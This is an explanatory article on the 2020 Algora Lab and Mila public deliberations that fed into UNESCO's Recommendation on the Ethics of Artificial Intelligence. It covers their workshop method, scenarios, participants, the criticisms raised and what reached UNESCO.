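# The 2020 Algora Lab and Mila deliberations on UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence

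## Why UNESCO consulted the public, and how Algora Lab and Mila came to run the deliberations

The Open Dialogue on AI Ethics (ODAI; in French, *Dialogue inclusif sur l'éthique de l'IA*) was a series of online discussions about the rules that governments should set for artificial intelligence (AI). Algora Lab, an ethics laboratory at Université de Montréal, and Mila, the Québec AI institute, ran it in the summer of 2020 for UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. By the organisers' count, 611 people from 54 countries took part. They discussed an early draft of UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, and the organisers wrote a report on the discussions for UNESCO's drafters. Member States adopted the Recommendation in November 2021. It is hard to tell how much of the text came from these discussions, because the drafters were also collecting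 comments through other channels and governments then negotiated the text.

### A standard without the force of a treaty

A UNESCO recommendation is a standard that Member States adopt together and then apply at home, each by its own means. Unlike a treaty, it does not bind them. Jan Kleijssen of the Council of Europe, which was considering its own AI treaty, explained the difference at a conference session in November 2020, transcribed in the Internet Governance Forum's *Strengthening Implementation Capacities for AI Ethics* (2020). He said that governments have an obligation under a binding text and others can hold them to account for it, whereas without one they have only made a commitment.

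UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020), the version on which the public commented, already included the duties that the Recommendation would place on states. Under this draft, Member States should take "appropriate steps, including whatever legislative or other measures may be required", within their own constitutional practice, to give effect to its principles. They should also bring the Recommendation to the attention of the public bodies, companies and other organisations that develop or use AI, and monitor and evaluate their own policies. A text of this kind works only if governments find it worth following, which is one reason it matters who contributed to it.

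UNESCO's General Conference, the assembly of its Member States, gave the mandate at its 40th session in November 2019. The delegates resolved that it was "timely and relevant" for UNESCO to prepare such an instrument, as quoted in UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021), and they wanted a text for their next session in 2021. Many other bodies had already published AI principles. Dafna Feinholz, a UNESCO official who spoke at the same session as Kleijssen, defended the new effort by pointing to UNESCO's global membership, its remit in culture and education as well as science, and its almost 30 years of work on bioethics and the ethics of science.

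In March 2020 UNESCO's Director-General, Audrey Azoulay, appointed an Ad Hoc Expert Group of 24 people, who served as individuals, not as government delegates. UNESCO's *Toward a Draft Text of a Recommendation* acknowledges that Japan helped pay for the preparatory work. Because the pandemic ruled out meeting in person, the group wrote its draft online from the end of March until early May, and UNESCO dated it 15 May 2020. The experts were to revise the draft by early September in light of public comments. Member States would then comment on it in writing and negotiate the text. They adopted it on 23 November 2021, according to the cover of UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

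### The text that participants had in front of them

The May 2020 version opens with six values: human dignity, respect for human rights and freedoms, trustworthiness, care for the environment, living in harmony, and leaving no one behind. Twelve principles make these values more concrete. Eight concern how people and AI systems interact: human flourishing, proportionality, human oversight, sustainability, diversity and inclusiveness, privacy, awareness and literacy, and governance that adapts to change and involves many stakeholders. The other four concern properties of the systems themselves: fairness, transparency and explainability, safety and security, and responsibility and accountability.

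The longest part is policy. In the organising team's own account of the project, Noiseau, Lanteigne and colleagues (2021), in *Le dialogue inclusif sur l'éthique de l'IA*, count 58 policy recommendations under 11 actions. Their figure matches the number of paragraphs between the start of the first action and the end of the last. Four of those paragraphs merely announce a goal, so a stricter count gives 54:

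| Goal | Policy action | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical stewardship | 1. Diversity and inclusiveness | 5 |
| Impact assessment | 2. Labour market changes | 4 |
| | 3. Social and economic impact | 6 |
| | 4. Culture and the environment | 6 |
| Capacity building | 5. Ethics education and awareness | 7 |
| | 6. Ethics research | 5 |
| Development and international cooperation | 7. Ethical use of AI in development | 3 |
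| | 8. International cooperation on AI ethics | 2 |
| Governance | 9. Governance mechanisms | 4 |
| | 10. Trustworthiness of AI systems | 4 |
| | 11. Responsibility, accountability and privacy | 8 |

The environment shares an action with culture, and one of that action's six recommendations covers it. Communication and information, one of UNESCO's fields, has no action of its own, although the opening paragraphs discuss journalism and disinformation. The recommendations also vary widely in how specific they are. Some are concrete enough to debate, such as the recommendations that states consider certifying AI systems much as they certify medical devices, and that they never give an AI system legal personality. The recommendation that states "encourage the ethical use of AI" in healthcare, agriculture and other areas of development is vaguer and harder to respond to.

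### A consultation in three parts

In the preamble to the May 2020 version, the experts acknowledged that low- and middle-income countries had played too small a part in the debate on AI ethics, and that local knowledge and other systems of values might be neglected as a result. The experts were badly placed to fill this gap themselves. Computer Weekly's *Unesco launches global consultation on AI ethics* (2020) reported that Azoulay appealed for as many people as possible to take part, so that the drafters could hear views from around the world while they were still at work. Noiseau and colleagues similarly describe the consultation's purpose as gathering a range of opinion from outside the experts' circle.

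The consultation had three parts. The first was an online survey, open to anyone until 31 July 2020. ActuIA (2020) relayed a call for answers, in English or French, from the general public, academics, engineers, civil society, companies and governments. The second was a series of regional and subregional video meetings with host countries and institutions, which UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the revised text of September, describes in its cover note. The third was a set of deliberation workshops for citizens and stakeholders, which partner organisations would run. UNESCO hoped to consult more than 50,000 people in all, according to Mila's *Global consultation on AI ethics* (2020), though the figure of 50,000 that UNESCO later published was a count of comments.

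### Algora Lab, Mila and the Montréal Declaration

Marc-Antoine Dilhac, a political philosopher who had written books on toleration and inclusion, founded Algora Lab in 2019 to study the ethics of AI and develop a deliberative approach to governing it. He is also an associate member of Mila, so the two partners shared a member from the start. Mila mainly does technical research. At the November 2020 session, Sasha Rubel of UNESCO introduced it as the world's largest academic research centre in deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on data. Mila received the Québec government's grant for the project, but Algora Lab seems to have done most of the design and coordination. Noiseau and colleagues, all seven of whom list Algora Lab as an affiliation, write that the deliberation was the lab's task.

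The partners could offer UNESCO a method they had already used. In 2017 Dilhac had started the project that became the Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of AI, a list of ten ethical principles with about sixty sub-principles. More than 500 people took part in the project's workshops. Its report, Déclaration de Montréal IA responsable (2018), describes work in public places, in the meeting rooms of professional bodies and at round tables of international experts. It lists three benefits of the approach: a collective way to arbitrate controversies about AI, better thinking about responsible AI, and more legitimacy for the resulting proposals.

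UNESCO's experts cite the Declaration in the preamble to the May 2020 version. The Declaration was the product of one society, as the team acknowledged in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a handbook by Dilhac, Mai and colleagues for people who wanted to hold their own deliberations. They presented the ten principles as a basis for dialogue between cultures. They also called the handbook "culturally tinted" and expected local hosts to adapt it. A Catalan edition (Algora Lab, 2020) has a preface dated 23 June, shortly before the workshops began. According to Noiseau and colleagues, nobody had yet tried an international citizens' deliberation on AI ethics.

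### Did the AI Civic Forum lead to the commission?

Algora Lab had already planned the AI Civic Forum, a scheme for online deliberations, face-to-face workshops and courses in AI literacy around the world. The Future Society, an organisation that works on AI governance, presented the scheme in November 2019 at the Paris Peace Forum, which had selected 116 projects from more than 800 applications. Algora Lab and the Observatory on the Societal Impacts of AI were partners. The Future Society announced at the time that the first consultation would "directly feed into" UNESCO's new instrument. It described Rubel, who spoke about the scheme on a panel at the Peace Forum, as its partner from UNESCO.

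Some of these people had already met in June 2019, when Dilhac introduced a round table in Paris. Moez Chakchouk, a senior UNESCO official, was a panellist, and Nicolas Miailhe, the president of The Future Society, gave the conclusion. The programme is Paris IAS's *Réussir un développement équitable et inclusif de l'intelligence artificielle* (2019).

The Forum is a plausible route to the ODAI commission, since by November 2019 Algora Lab wanted a role of this kind and had contacts at UNESCO who knew it. The link is still a guess, because the organisers' accounts do not confirm it. In Mila's announcement of July 2020, a Québec minister stated that UNESCO had chosen Mila and Algora Lab, without explaining how, and Dilhac named the Montréal Declaration as the model. Noiseau and colleagues also cite the Declaration and do not mention the Forum. An invitation to one of the Canadian workshops,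 Sustainability in the Digital Age's *UNESCO is requesting a citizen deliberation on AI*, describes the sessions as UNESCO's request, but does not explain how UNESCO chose its partners.

### What the organisers meant by deliberation

Dilhac and colleagues distinguish three ways of involving citizens. Consultation means collecting opinions that people have already formed on a topic fixed in advance. Deliberation means exchanging arguments to reach a collective decision. Participants should learn from it, and they may change their minds. They do not have to agree, but they should work out what they have in common, where they differ and why. Co-construction means involving citizens in the whole process, from the first ideas to the finished product.

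By these definitions, ODAI could be a deliberation at most. Participants received a text that 24 experts had already written, and only those experts, and later governments, had the power to change it. The project's page on the Montréal Declaration's website, *UNESCO's Open Dialogue On AI*, nevertheless credits it with the Declaration's "co-construction method", which seems to overstate the participants' role. For UNESCO, the workshops were one more source of comments, however much the participants debated.

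The first of two arguments for deliberation concerns quality. According to the handbook, AI reaches into every sphere of life and nobody can measure all its effects, so scientists' knowledge needs to be supplemented with that of users and the people AI affects. Noiseau and colleagues add that published AI guidelines had largely converged on the same few principles, though they differed somewhat on how to interpret and apply them. Another panel of experts would probably arrive at the same list. People who live in a particular place can add what such a list lacks, a sense of what fairness or privacy requires there. Noiseau and colleagues also cite the political theorist Bernard Manin's view that discussion informs people's preferences and can change them, which a survey cannot do.

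The other part is about legitimacy. Participants in a deliberation speak as equals and give their reasons in public, which is supposed to give a decision an authority that experts' decisions often lack. Dilhac and colleagues say the participants must be numerous and varied for this to work. The argument from quality requires less, because ten well-chosen people could find a serious gap in a draft without representing anybody, though they could hardly give it a mandate.

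Noiseau and colleagues also discuss objections to their own method. Some critics say that public consultations on technology focus on efficient means without questioning the ends, or that institutions use deliberation to make people accept a technology that is coming anyway. Feminist critics object that the deliberative ideal rewards impartial, general argument over lived experience. In their article, Noiseau and colleagues describe a consultation on nanotechnology in which one participant refused to listen to opposing arguments and maintained that the whole field served only to control living things for private profit. The organisers eventually excluded this person and attributed the episode to a recruitment failure. ODAI was open to a similar charge, since its participants were to discuss recommendations that UNESCO had already framed. The handbook allows for disagreement, which helps somewhat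 if the people who write the summaries record it.

### The plan of July 2020

Mila announced the project on 8 July 2020. Mila and Algora Lab planned to hold about 60 workshops in 25 countries and five languages, with more than 500 citizens. They would train a network of local "ambassadors" to help organise them. The plan implied eight or nine people per workshop, but the team eventually held 48 sessions, some of them much larger. The organisers had first intended to meet participants in person, but the pandemic moved nearly everything online.

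Québec contributed $65,000, of which $35,000 came from its ministry of international relations and $30,000 from the Fonds de recherche du Québec, the province's research funding body. The Canadian Commission for UNESCO acted as intermediary. The grant comes to less than $1,100 for each of the 60 workshops, before the costs of training, materials and the final report. Noiseau and colleagues also list the Canadian government and Mila itself as funders, but a project on this scale clearly relied on local hosts. The notice for one session, Justicia's *Public Consultation on UNESCO's Recommendation on AI Ethics* (2020), lists UNESCO among the supporters but doesn't mention money. Québec had its own reasons to fund the project. Nadine Girault, its minister of international relations, welcomed UNESCO's choice as a sign of Montréal's standing in AI ethics.

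The team had to give the expert group a report at the end of August, less than two months after the announcement. By then the experts were already revising their text, and the new draft they sent to Member States is dated 7 September.

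## How the workshops worked, July and August 2020

The sessions ran from 15 July to 10 August 2020, according to Justicia's *ODAI UNESCO* (2020). At least one seems to have taken place a day later, since Noiseau and colleagues date a session of Indigenous participants to 11 August (they print the year as 2019, presumably by mistake). Algora Lab and Mila used two formats. Deliberation workshops were meant for 8 to 10 people and lasted 2 hours 45 minutes. "Delibinars", a cross between a deliberation and a webinar, brought together larger groups for about two hours.

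### Local facilitators

The team had about a month to consult people around the world, so it recruited local facilitators through academic, professional, diplomatic and personal networks. Each facilitator helped find participants, organised and led a session, and wrote the summary. Noiseau and colleagues argue that local facilitators made the discussions more welcoming because they spoke the participants' language, understood their cultural codes and already had some standing in the community. This is plausible, but they don't compare these sessions with ones led by outsiders.

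Team members trained the facilitators one by one in six skills, from the basics of AI to the tools for running a workshop. They also supplied thematic sheets, a facilitation guide and a note-taking guide. Two team members answered questions, helped with logistics and made recruitment posters.

The facilitators' version of *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, the project's handbook, allots one hour to training, two and a half to preparation and one to writing up the results. Including the workshop itself, the work takes just over seven hours. An hour of training isn't much for someone new to both AI and facilitation, but the instructions were clear. Facilitators were to keep strict time, go round the table so that everyone spoke, and stay out of the argument. They were also to aim for gender parity, invite young adults and people from marginalised communities, and mix occupations. The team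 suggested a local student as notetaker.

### Themes, scenarios and thematic sheets

Noiseau and colleagues write that they approached the Recommendation through seven themes, drawn from UNESCO's fields of work and the draft's priorities. They list data access, diversity and inclusion, education, environment, trust and responsibility, and accountability, which makes seven if trust and responsibility are counted separately and six otherwise.

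Facilitators reported on a form called the *Facilitators Summary Sheet*, which lists seven use cases, or scenarios, each a concrete situation in which someone uses AI. The list doesn't show how many themes there were, because the team numbered themes and use cases separately. Education, for example, is theme 2 but scenario 3.

Six of the seven use cases appear as short illustrated stories in Dilhac, Mai and colleagues' *Pensar la intel·ligència artificial responsable* (2020), the Catalan edition of the handbook. The seventh concerns AI and the preservation of languages.

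| Scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1. Recruitment | A firm that wants a diverse staff trains an algorithm on its past hires, and the algorithm selects only men for interview. |
| 2. Health data | An insurer gives Elias a connected watch and a health app. When he falls ill, it refuses to pay because its system has classed him as high-risk. |
| 3. Education | A school tries out a program that teaches English without a teacher and builds a profile of each pupil. |
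| 4. Health crisis | In a pandemic, a hospital sends home Hakim, a delivery worker with an injured ankle, because a tracing app rates his infection risk as high. |
| 5. Climate | A couple want an energy-saving smart house until a friend points out the mining, waste and data centres behind it. |
| 6. Misinformation | Sofia clicks on an article claiming that the Earth is a cube. Her feed fills with similar articles, and about a week later she is sharing them. |

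The team wanted scenarios that could plausibly happen soon and that brought values into conflict, without a prescribed answer. But all except the education story end with someone harmed, misled or warned, so most groups probably came to UNESCO's text with a failure of AI fresh in their minds. That would help them more with finding gaps in the text's protections than with the recommendations that promote AI's benefits.

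The thematic sheets for facilitators restored some balance. The one on education, *Topical Summary 2*, begins with benefits, such as lessons that adapt to each pupil and distance learning for rural areas without schools. It then covers unequal access, personal data and the loss of contact with teachers, and describes a real product, the Century application, which adjusts content and exams to a student's strengths and weaknesses. The rest consists of the UNESCO paragraphs that the group had to assess and questions for reviving a stalled discussion.

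The sheet quotes only part of paragraph 57, on certifying AI systems. It omits UNESCO's warning against burdening small firms with paperwork and its requirement for regular monitoring, with re-certification if necessary. A facilitator who relied on the sheet could have led a group to criticise the paragraph for lacking safeguards it contained.

### One workshop, step by step

The project's own sheet pairs the education scenario with paragraph 71 of the May 2020 version, and this pair shows how the procedure worked. The participants' answers below are illustrations and do not come from a recorded session.

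The first 15 minutes are for introductions. The facilitator explains that the group's contributions will feed into UNESCO's work, and participants introduce themselves in at most 30 seconds each. As an icebreaker, the facilitator asks them which AI invention would improve their daily lives.

The next 30 minutes cover the use case. After a short presentation of the theme, the facilitator reads the scenario aloud. In it, the Albert Einstein school is trying out AthenIA, a program for teaching English. Pupils still come to class, but nobody teaches them. Each wears an electronic headband that records their voice and reads what they write, and the program uses these data to adapt group activities and set individual homework. The same data count towards the final assessment and the decision on whether a pupil moves up a class.

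Participants have five minutes to write down the values, principles and ethical issues they see in the story. They then explain their choices in turn, while the facilitator puts them on virtual sticky notes in Miro, an online whiteboard, and groups similar ones. The participants select three priority issues from these, which should be tensions between values. For AthenIA, they might choose personalised teaching against privacy, efficiency against human contact, and thorough records against a pupil's chance of a fresh start after a bad year. The facilitator reads out the related UNESCO recommendations, and everyone takes a 10-minute break.

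Paragraph 71 concerns research. Member States should encourage studies of AI in teaching, teacher training and e-learning, always with "an adequate impact assessment" covering the quality of education and the effects on students and teachers. They should also ensure that AI "empowers and enhances the experience for both groups". In the third step, which lasts 30 minutes, participants rate this paragraph and the others on three criteria:

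| Criterion | Question | Possible ratings | Paragraph 71, for illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Does the recommendation suit the use case? | Relevant, not very relevant, irrelevant | Relevant: it deals with AI in teaching |
| Sufficiency | Does it answer the main ethical questions that the case raises? | Sufficient, not very sufficient, insufficient | Insufficient: it sets no limits on the headband data |
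| Applicability | Could someone put it into practice? | Applicable, not very applicable, not applicable | Not very applicable: many schools could not pay for the assessment |

The definition of sufficiency in the table comes from Noiseau and colleagues, but in the script that facilitators read aloud, "sufficient" means "proportionate". A modest research programme might be a proportionate response to AthenIA and still leave the question of the headband data unresolved. Groups may therefore have meant different things by the same rating.

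Each rating scale had one favourable option and two unfavourable ones, so a participant with a small reservation had to choose between full approval and "not very". This may have lowered the ratings. The ratings also apply only to the AthenIA use case, so a group that found a paragraph irrelevant to it was not rejecting the paragraph for other purposes.

Participants first spend five minutes rating the recommendations alone, then present their ratings and reasons. The group must then choose a single rating on each criterion for each recommendation. The guide gives no rule for voting or averaging. Participants decide by discussion, and the facilitator may point out where they agree or differ. Suppose five of eight people find paragraph 71 insufficient, while three think an impact assessment would catch most problems and prefer "not very sufficient". The five might persuade the three, or the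 whole group might settle for the milder rating.

The education sheet quotes four paragraphs for assessment, so each group has to agree on twelve ratings in less than 25 minutes, or about two minutes each. Hosts could reduce the number of ratings by choosing fewer paragraphs. Sustainability in the Digital Age scheduled two and a half hours for its session on 28 July. Its invitation quoted only one policy recommendation, paragraph 65 on the environmental impact of AI, and pointed readers to a related value and principle in paragraphs 18 and 29.

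The longest step, an hour of criticism and rewriting, follows a second 10-minute break. The facilitator rereads the recommendations and goes round the table for each question. Participants can ask for clarification, make small or large corrections, add something or replace the whole text. The sheet has prompts about when AI in education is desirable, whether students should have a right to be forgotten so that past behaviour doesn't hurt their future, and who is responsible when a student contests an assessment. A group might respond by adding a sentence to paragraph 71 that lets a teacher decide whether a pupil moves up a class.

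One prompt is misleading. Paragraph 71 encourages research on the use of AI in education, but the sheet presents it as encouraging the use itself and includes the question of whether states should encourage AI-assisted learning. A group that followed the prompt closely could have spent much of its hour on a proposal that was not in the paragraph.

In the last 10 minutes, the facilitator sums up the group's issues, ratings and proposed changes, and asks permission to take a screenshot as evidence that the session took place. Participants receive a survey a few days later and can email further thoughts to Algora Lab until 31 July.

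### What the facilitators sent back

Facilitators all had until 31 July to return a completed summary sheet, the participants' consent forms, and one screenshot each of the meeting and the Miro board. Sessions continued into August, so facilitators of the later ones must have had more time. The guide recommends recording the discussion if everyone consents, but the recording is not on the list of items to return.

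The team in Montréal therefore relied heavily on the *Facilitators Summary Sheet*. Facilitators used it to record the number of people present by gender, with separate lines for racialised and disabled women and men, and to judge how well the group had understood AI and ethics. They listed the three ethical issues and the main arguments for each. For each recommendation, they recorded the group's three ratings, the arguments, any disagreements, the negative effects participants feared, and who should enforce it. At the end, they named three things worth retaining from the discussion, which could include a feeling or emotion.

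The form has spaces for only two recommendations, half the number quoted on the education sheet. It has no space for new wording, although the group had just spent an hour on criticism and rewriting. Noiseau and colleagues report that the workshops produced alternative wordings and new policies, so facilitators must have fitted them in under other headings or sent them separately.

The form had no space for individual ratings, so three dissenters in a group of eight appeared on it only if the facilitator described their objection under disagreements. The team had expected every workshop to reach an agreement, and most did. It encouraged facilitators to report positions that remained irreconcilable, and Noiseau and colleagues believe that this kept minority views from disappearing. That depended on the judgement of the facilitator, who had often helped to choose the participants. Having a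 notetaker gave some protection against a one-sided summary.

### The delibinar, and how many people deliberated

The team created the delibinar because it could gather more people with less effort, usually through the networks of partner organisations, and because it yielded more "quantitative" data. The inclusion criteria were similar to those for the workshops. Justicia advertised a two-hour public session for 29 July that was probably a delibinar, though the word doesn't appear in the notice.

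Noiseau and colleagues acknowledge that participants can formulate and exchange fewer arguments in less time. The format lets them express opinions but does not fully allow them to revise their preferences or reach a common decision.

In all, 287 people took part in 37 deliberation workshops and 324 in 11 delibinars. The workshops averaged just under 8 participants, slightly below the intended minimum, and the delibinars more than 29. If there had been no presentations and participants had shared the time equally, each would have had about four minutes to speak in a two-hour delibinar and almost 19 minutes in a workshop, excluding breaks.

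About 53% of the participants therefore took part in the format that the organisers do not consider a full deliberation. Public descriptions of the project tend to obscure the difference between the formats. Justicia, for example, counts all of the more than 600 people as participants in "deliberative workshops".

The difference also matters for judging whether the project met its targets. The team held 48 sessions, a fifth fewer than the 60 or so that Mila had announced, and exceeded the target of 500 participants by more than 100 only because of the delibinars. The 37 workshops alone amounted to about 62% of the planned number of sessions and drew 287 participants, 57% of the target.

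## Who took part, what they said, and what they objected to

### The participants

Algora Lab and Mila wanted views from many parts of the world, but Noiseau and colleagues admit that the participants did not resemble the world's population. Some of their figures seem to describe everyone who attended, while others describe only those who answered the survey the team sent out afterward.

| Characteristic | Share | People the figure covers |
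|---|---|---|
| Women | 49% | All participants |
| Men | 51% | All participants |
| University degree | 73% | Participants, possibly only survey respondents |
| Aged 18 to 34 | 65% | Survey respondents |
| Identify with a marginalised group | 41% | Survey respondents |

The gender figures probably come from the facilitators, whose guide, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, included an instruction to count the men and women present during the introductions. The two shares add up to 100%, so either almost no non-binary people came or nobody counted them. The source of the education figure is less clear. Noiseau and colleagues give it for participants in general, but the facilitators' summary sheet had lines for gender, race and disability, so the figure seems more likely to come from the survey.

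Noiseau and colleagues don't give the survey's response rate, which makes the 41% hard to interpret. If a third of the 611 participants replied, 41% of them would be about 84 people, or 14% of all participants. Respondents also decided for themselves whether they belonged to a marginalised group, so a disabled professor and a refugee could both have said yes.

The team achieved its goal of gender parity, but young people were overrepresented and no respondent was aged 65 to 74. Noiseau and colleagues point out that young adults usually have too little say in politics, which is a fair reason to accept some imbalance. The instructions to facilitators probably contributed to it, since they included a request for people aged 18 to 35 but none for older people.

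The education figure is the most uneven, and recruitment through academic, professional and diplomatic networks would tend to skew it. Open invitations may not have helped much. Sustainability in the Digital Age invited the public to its Canadian session by explaining that UNESCO was preparing "a global standard-setting recommendation", which would mostly attract people who already follow that kind of work. Taking part also required an internet connection and a device. Noiseau and colleagues attribute the uneven participation to economic situation, class, education and cultural norms, and local facilitators could do very little about any of these except cultural norms.

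The figure of 54 countries is also weaker evidence of global reach than it sounds. The average was about 11 participants per country, and Noiseau and colleagues publish no breakdown. More than six countries had no session of their own, since the team held only 48 and some countries had several. One person who joined an international call could have added a country to the list.

The total of 611 may include some people twice, because it adds attendance at the workshops to attendance at the delibinars, and a few people probably went to more than one session. Ballard (2020), in *The Kids Code Jeunesse Opinion on Trustworthy AI*, mentions three sessions that involved Kids Code Jeunesse, a Canadian organisation that teaches children about coding and AI. It hosted one for teenagers, and members of its team contributed to a workshop on education with The Future Society and a delibinar on health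 that the Montreal AI Ethics Institute facilitated. In its September 2020 draft, UNESCO reported approximately 500 participants, perhaps because it used the target Mila had announced.

### Agreement among similar people

Noiseau and colleagues reply that they wanted a set of arguments that people converged on by reasoning together, not a globally representative sample or universal results. That is a good defence of using the deliberations to improve a draft, since participants don't have to be representative to spot a gap. But it does little to support the exercise's legitimacy, for which the team's own handbook requires many varied participants.

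Agreement is also stronger evidence when it comes from people with different backgrounds. If a nurse, a farmer and a banker on three continents all conclude that a paragraph is too weak, that is some evidence that it is, because they are unlikely to share the same blind spot. Eight graduates in their twenties might reach the same conclusion only because they have read the same articles.

Noiseau and colleagues report that several common positions emerged whatever the cultural context. But they saw this tendency most clearly in countries that held several deliberations and where participants had a similar education, social class and knowledge of AI. That pattern is consistent with shared backgrounds having produced much of the agreement, which weakens the argument that representativeness didn't matter.

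Participants' backgrounds may not be the whole explanation. Where a country held several sessions, the team had more summaries to compare and could spot a pattern more easily. Some of the agreement across cultures might come from the materials, because groups in different countries used the same scenarios and prompts. Noiseau and colleagues don't name the positions that appeared across cultures. A list of them, with the groups that held each one, would help settle the question.

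### The report to UNESCO

Algora Lab published the team's report in 2020 with the same main title as the team's later article and the subtitle *Contributions à la recommandation de l'UNESCO sur l'éthique de l'IA*. Participants' proposals come before the full methodology, which is in the fourth section and starts on page 66. This section covers only what Noiseau and colleagues drew from the report for their 2021 article, plus one set of proposals that a host has described.

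Noiseau and colleagues give no totals for the groups' ratings, so it is unclear which of the 58 recommendations were rated poorly. Totals would be hard to interpret anyway, because groups rated different paragraphs against different scenarios.

The project passed on five concerns in particular: inequalities of power between countries, the importance of local context, discrimination by algorithms against people with several overlapping disadvantages, the lack of recommendations on information and communication, and the emotional and relational effects of AI. Any reader could find the gap on information and communication in the May 2020 version. The concern about power is different because a small correction to a single paragraph would not resolve it.

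More detail is available on the environment than on any other theme, thanks to the session that Kids Code Jeunesse hosted for teenagers on 8 August. The young Canadians went well beyond UNESCO's single policy recommendation on the subject. According to Kids Code Jeunesse's *KCJ hosts UNESCO Youth Open Dialogue on AI Ethics*, page 41 of the report sets out their proposals on climate justice and land justice for Indigenous communities in Canada (First Nations, Inuit and Métis) and in other countries.

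Balllard quotes several of the teenagers. One wanted companies to answer for where they get their resources and how they train their AI. Another objected to treating workers as disposable. A third thought individuals' choices would have some effect but large organisations could achieve more in the long run. The project's climate scenario, about the hidden costs of a smart house, may have prompted some of these comments. The quotations are not a neutral selection, because Balllard was using them to argue for changes to a white paper by Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser.

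### The Indigenous peoples' session

The harshest criticism that Noiseau and colleagues report came from Indigenous participants from several countries, who met in their own session on 11 August 2020. They described UNESCO's consultation as tokenistic, and Noiseau and colleagues accept that this was also true of their own project to some extent. Tokenism here means including historically marginalised communities superficially or for publicity. Some participants also believed that the agenda and even the results were fixed in advance. They disliked that their session came near the end of the process, and they asked UNESCO to involve Indigenous peoples genuinely and earlier.

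The dates support the complaint about lateness. Justicia gives 10 August as the last day of the sessions, so this session apparently took place after the official end. The experts met to revise their draft from 31 August to 4 September, as UNESCO (2020) announced at the time. In the 20 days between the session and that meeting, the team had to receive a summary of the session, add it to a report on the whole project and deliver the report, and the experts had to read it.

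The agenda was also largely fixed, since the experts had finished their draft in May and the team had already chosen the themes. The claim that the results were predetermined is harder to assess, because the experts still had to revise the draft and could in principle have changed anything in it.

UNESCO had held some discussions about AI before it set up the expert group, but Noiseau and colleagues know of no consultation specifically with Indigenous peoples. They agree that an institutional framework constrained the exercise and that the experts had written the document without first asking Indigenous peoples for their views. In the report to UNESCO, they tried to include opinions that were very critical of the Recommendation.

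They also point to the lack of time. They suggest that participants probably knew the team had to submit its report very soon, which may have contributed to the impression that their views would not receive enough attention. With more time, the team could have organised more separate workshops for Indigenous and other marginalised communities, in a form those communities found satisfactory.

This part of the response is less convincing because it treats the complaint partly as a matter of perception. The participants were right about the order of events, and more time in August would not have changed who wrote the draft in April.

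UNESCO could have found Indigenous experts on AI before the drafting began. In July 2020, after 20 months of discussions, an international group of these experts published a position paper, "Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence". Davidson (2020) reports that the group's two workshops included people from Indigenous communities in Aotearoa (New Zealand), Australia, North America and the Pacific. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, supported the work. The group started from Indigenous knowledge and asked how people might design AI around it, whereas participants in the August session had to start from UNESCO's text.

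The complaint continued after the project ended. In a later concept note, the United Nations Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA) warns that Indigenous peoples still lack meaningful participation in developing AI regulations and ethical frameworks. It also cites UNESCO's Recommendation as a framework that emphasises inclusive governance.

### Objections to deliberation itself

The Indigenous participants objected to the way UNESCO had consulted them. Other critics distrust the method, saying it addresses how to reach goals efficiently but not what the goals should be. The French political scientist Loïc Blondiaux, whom Noiseau and colleagues cite, has said that such exercises often take the politics out of an issue in the service of a neoliberal project.

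ODAI's rating criteria fit this description rather well, since none of the three concerns rejecting the technology. The hour of criticism and rewriting gave groups more freedom. The education sheet, for example, prompted groups to discuss when AI in schools was desirable. Some participants also raised political questions. One teenager Ballard quotes thought it hard to leave a capitalist system but added that "we need more regulations instead of profit".

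Critics also suspect that a consensus reached by reasonable discussion may just be the opinion of the people who already dominate. The political theorist Chantal Mouffe argues that deliberation reduces real political conflict to a consensus that reflects the prevailing ideology. Anyone who refuses to compromise looks uncooperative, like the opponent of nanotechnology whom the organisers of an earlier consultation excluded. ODAI's guide did not tell facilitators to exclude anyone, but it required them to be "conciliatory in managing disagreements" and to make sure that people argued in good faith. Facilitators also helped to recruit the participants, so a committed opponent of AI might never have been invited.

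Deliberation also presupposes that participants speak as equals, but they often don't. Noiseau and colleagues cite research showing that women speak less than men because of how they are brought up. ODAI's practice of going round the table probably helped. But facilitators were asked to report on the summary sheet how many women attended, not how long they spoke, so the 49% figure doesn't show that women had half the speaking time.

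The critics suspect that institutions use deliberation to win acceptance for a technology. This is awkward for the team, because Noiseau and colleagues list legitimacy among the benefits of deliberation for international organisations. They mean that deliberation can lend legitimacy to the rules on AI, whereas the critics worry that it will do the same for AI itself. The two are hard to separate in a text that asks states to encourage the use of AI in healthcare and agriculture.

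### Separate sessions and unresolved disagreements

The team responded to these problems mainly by holding sessions for particular groups. It organised two for women, which were also open to non-binary people, and others with young people. It also supported a session for the Mi'kmaq, an Indigenous people in Canada. Counting the international Indigenous session, there were at least six. Noiseau and colleagues believe these sessions brought out each group's own concerns and knowledge and broadened the idea of what counts as a reasonable argument.

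The international Indigenous session is good evidence for this. In a mixed group, with a strict timekeeper and a list of ratings to agree on, one or two Indigenous participants would have had little chance to challenge the whole consultation. Noiseau and colleagues give no comparable example from the women's sessions or the Mi'kmaq session, so it is hard to say what those sessions added.

The main safeguard for mixed groups was the instruction that facilitators report irreconcilable positions. Noiseau and colleagues don't say how many workshops failed to reach an agreement or describe any of the positions reported as irreconcilable.

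Separate sessions also limit deliberation, which should give people a chance to change their minds when they hear other people's arguments. When one group raises an objection in its own session, the others learn of it only through the final report. Almost all the other groups had already finished by 11 August, when the Indigenous participants made the charge of tokenism.

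## What reached the adopted text, and how the method was used afterwards

The expert group dated its revised draft 7 September 2020, about a week after the team's report was due. Unless the team sent material early, the experts had only that week to use the report, along with everything else the consultation had produced.

### What UNESCO counted

UNESCO reports on the cover of its September 2020 draft that the online survey drew more than 800 responses, the regional and subregional meetings more than 500 participants, and the deliberation workshops about 500. Roughly three in ten of the people consulted took part through ODAI, whether one uses UNESCO's workshop figure or the organisers' count of 611.

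The three channels produced more than 50,000 comments, but UNESCO does not break the total down by channel. The survey may account for most of them, since 800 people commenting on 50 passages each would produce 40,000. It is also unclear how UNESCO counted workshop contributions. A new sentence agreed on by eight people might have counted as one comment or eight.

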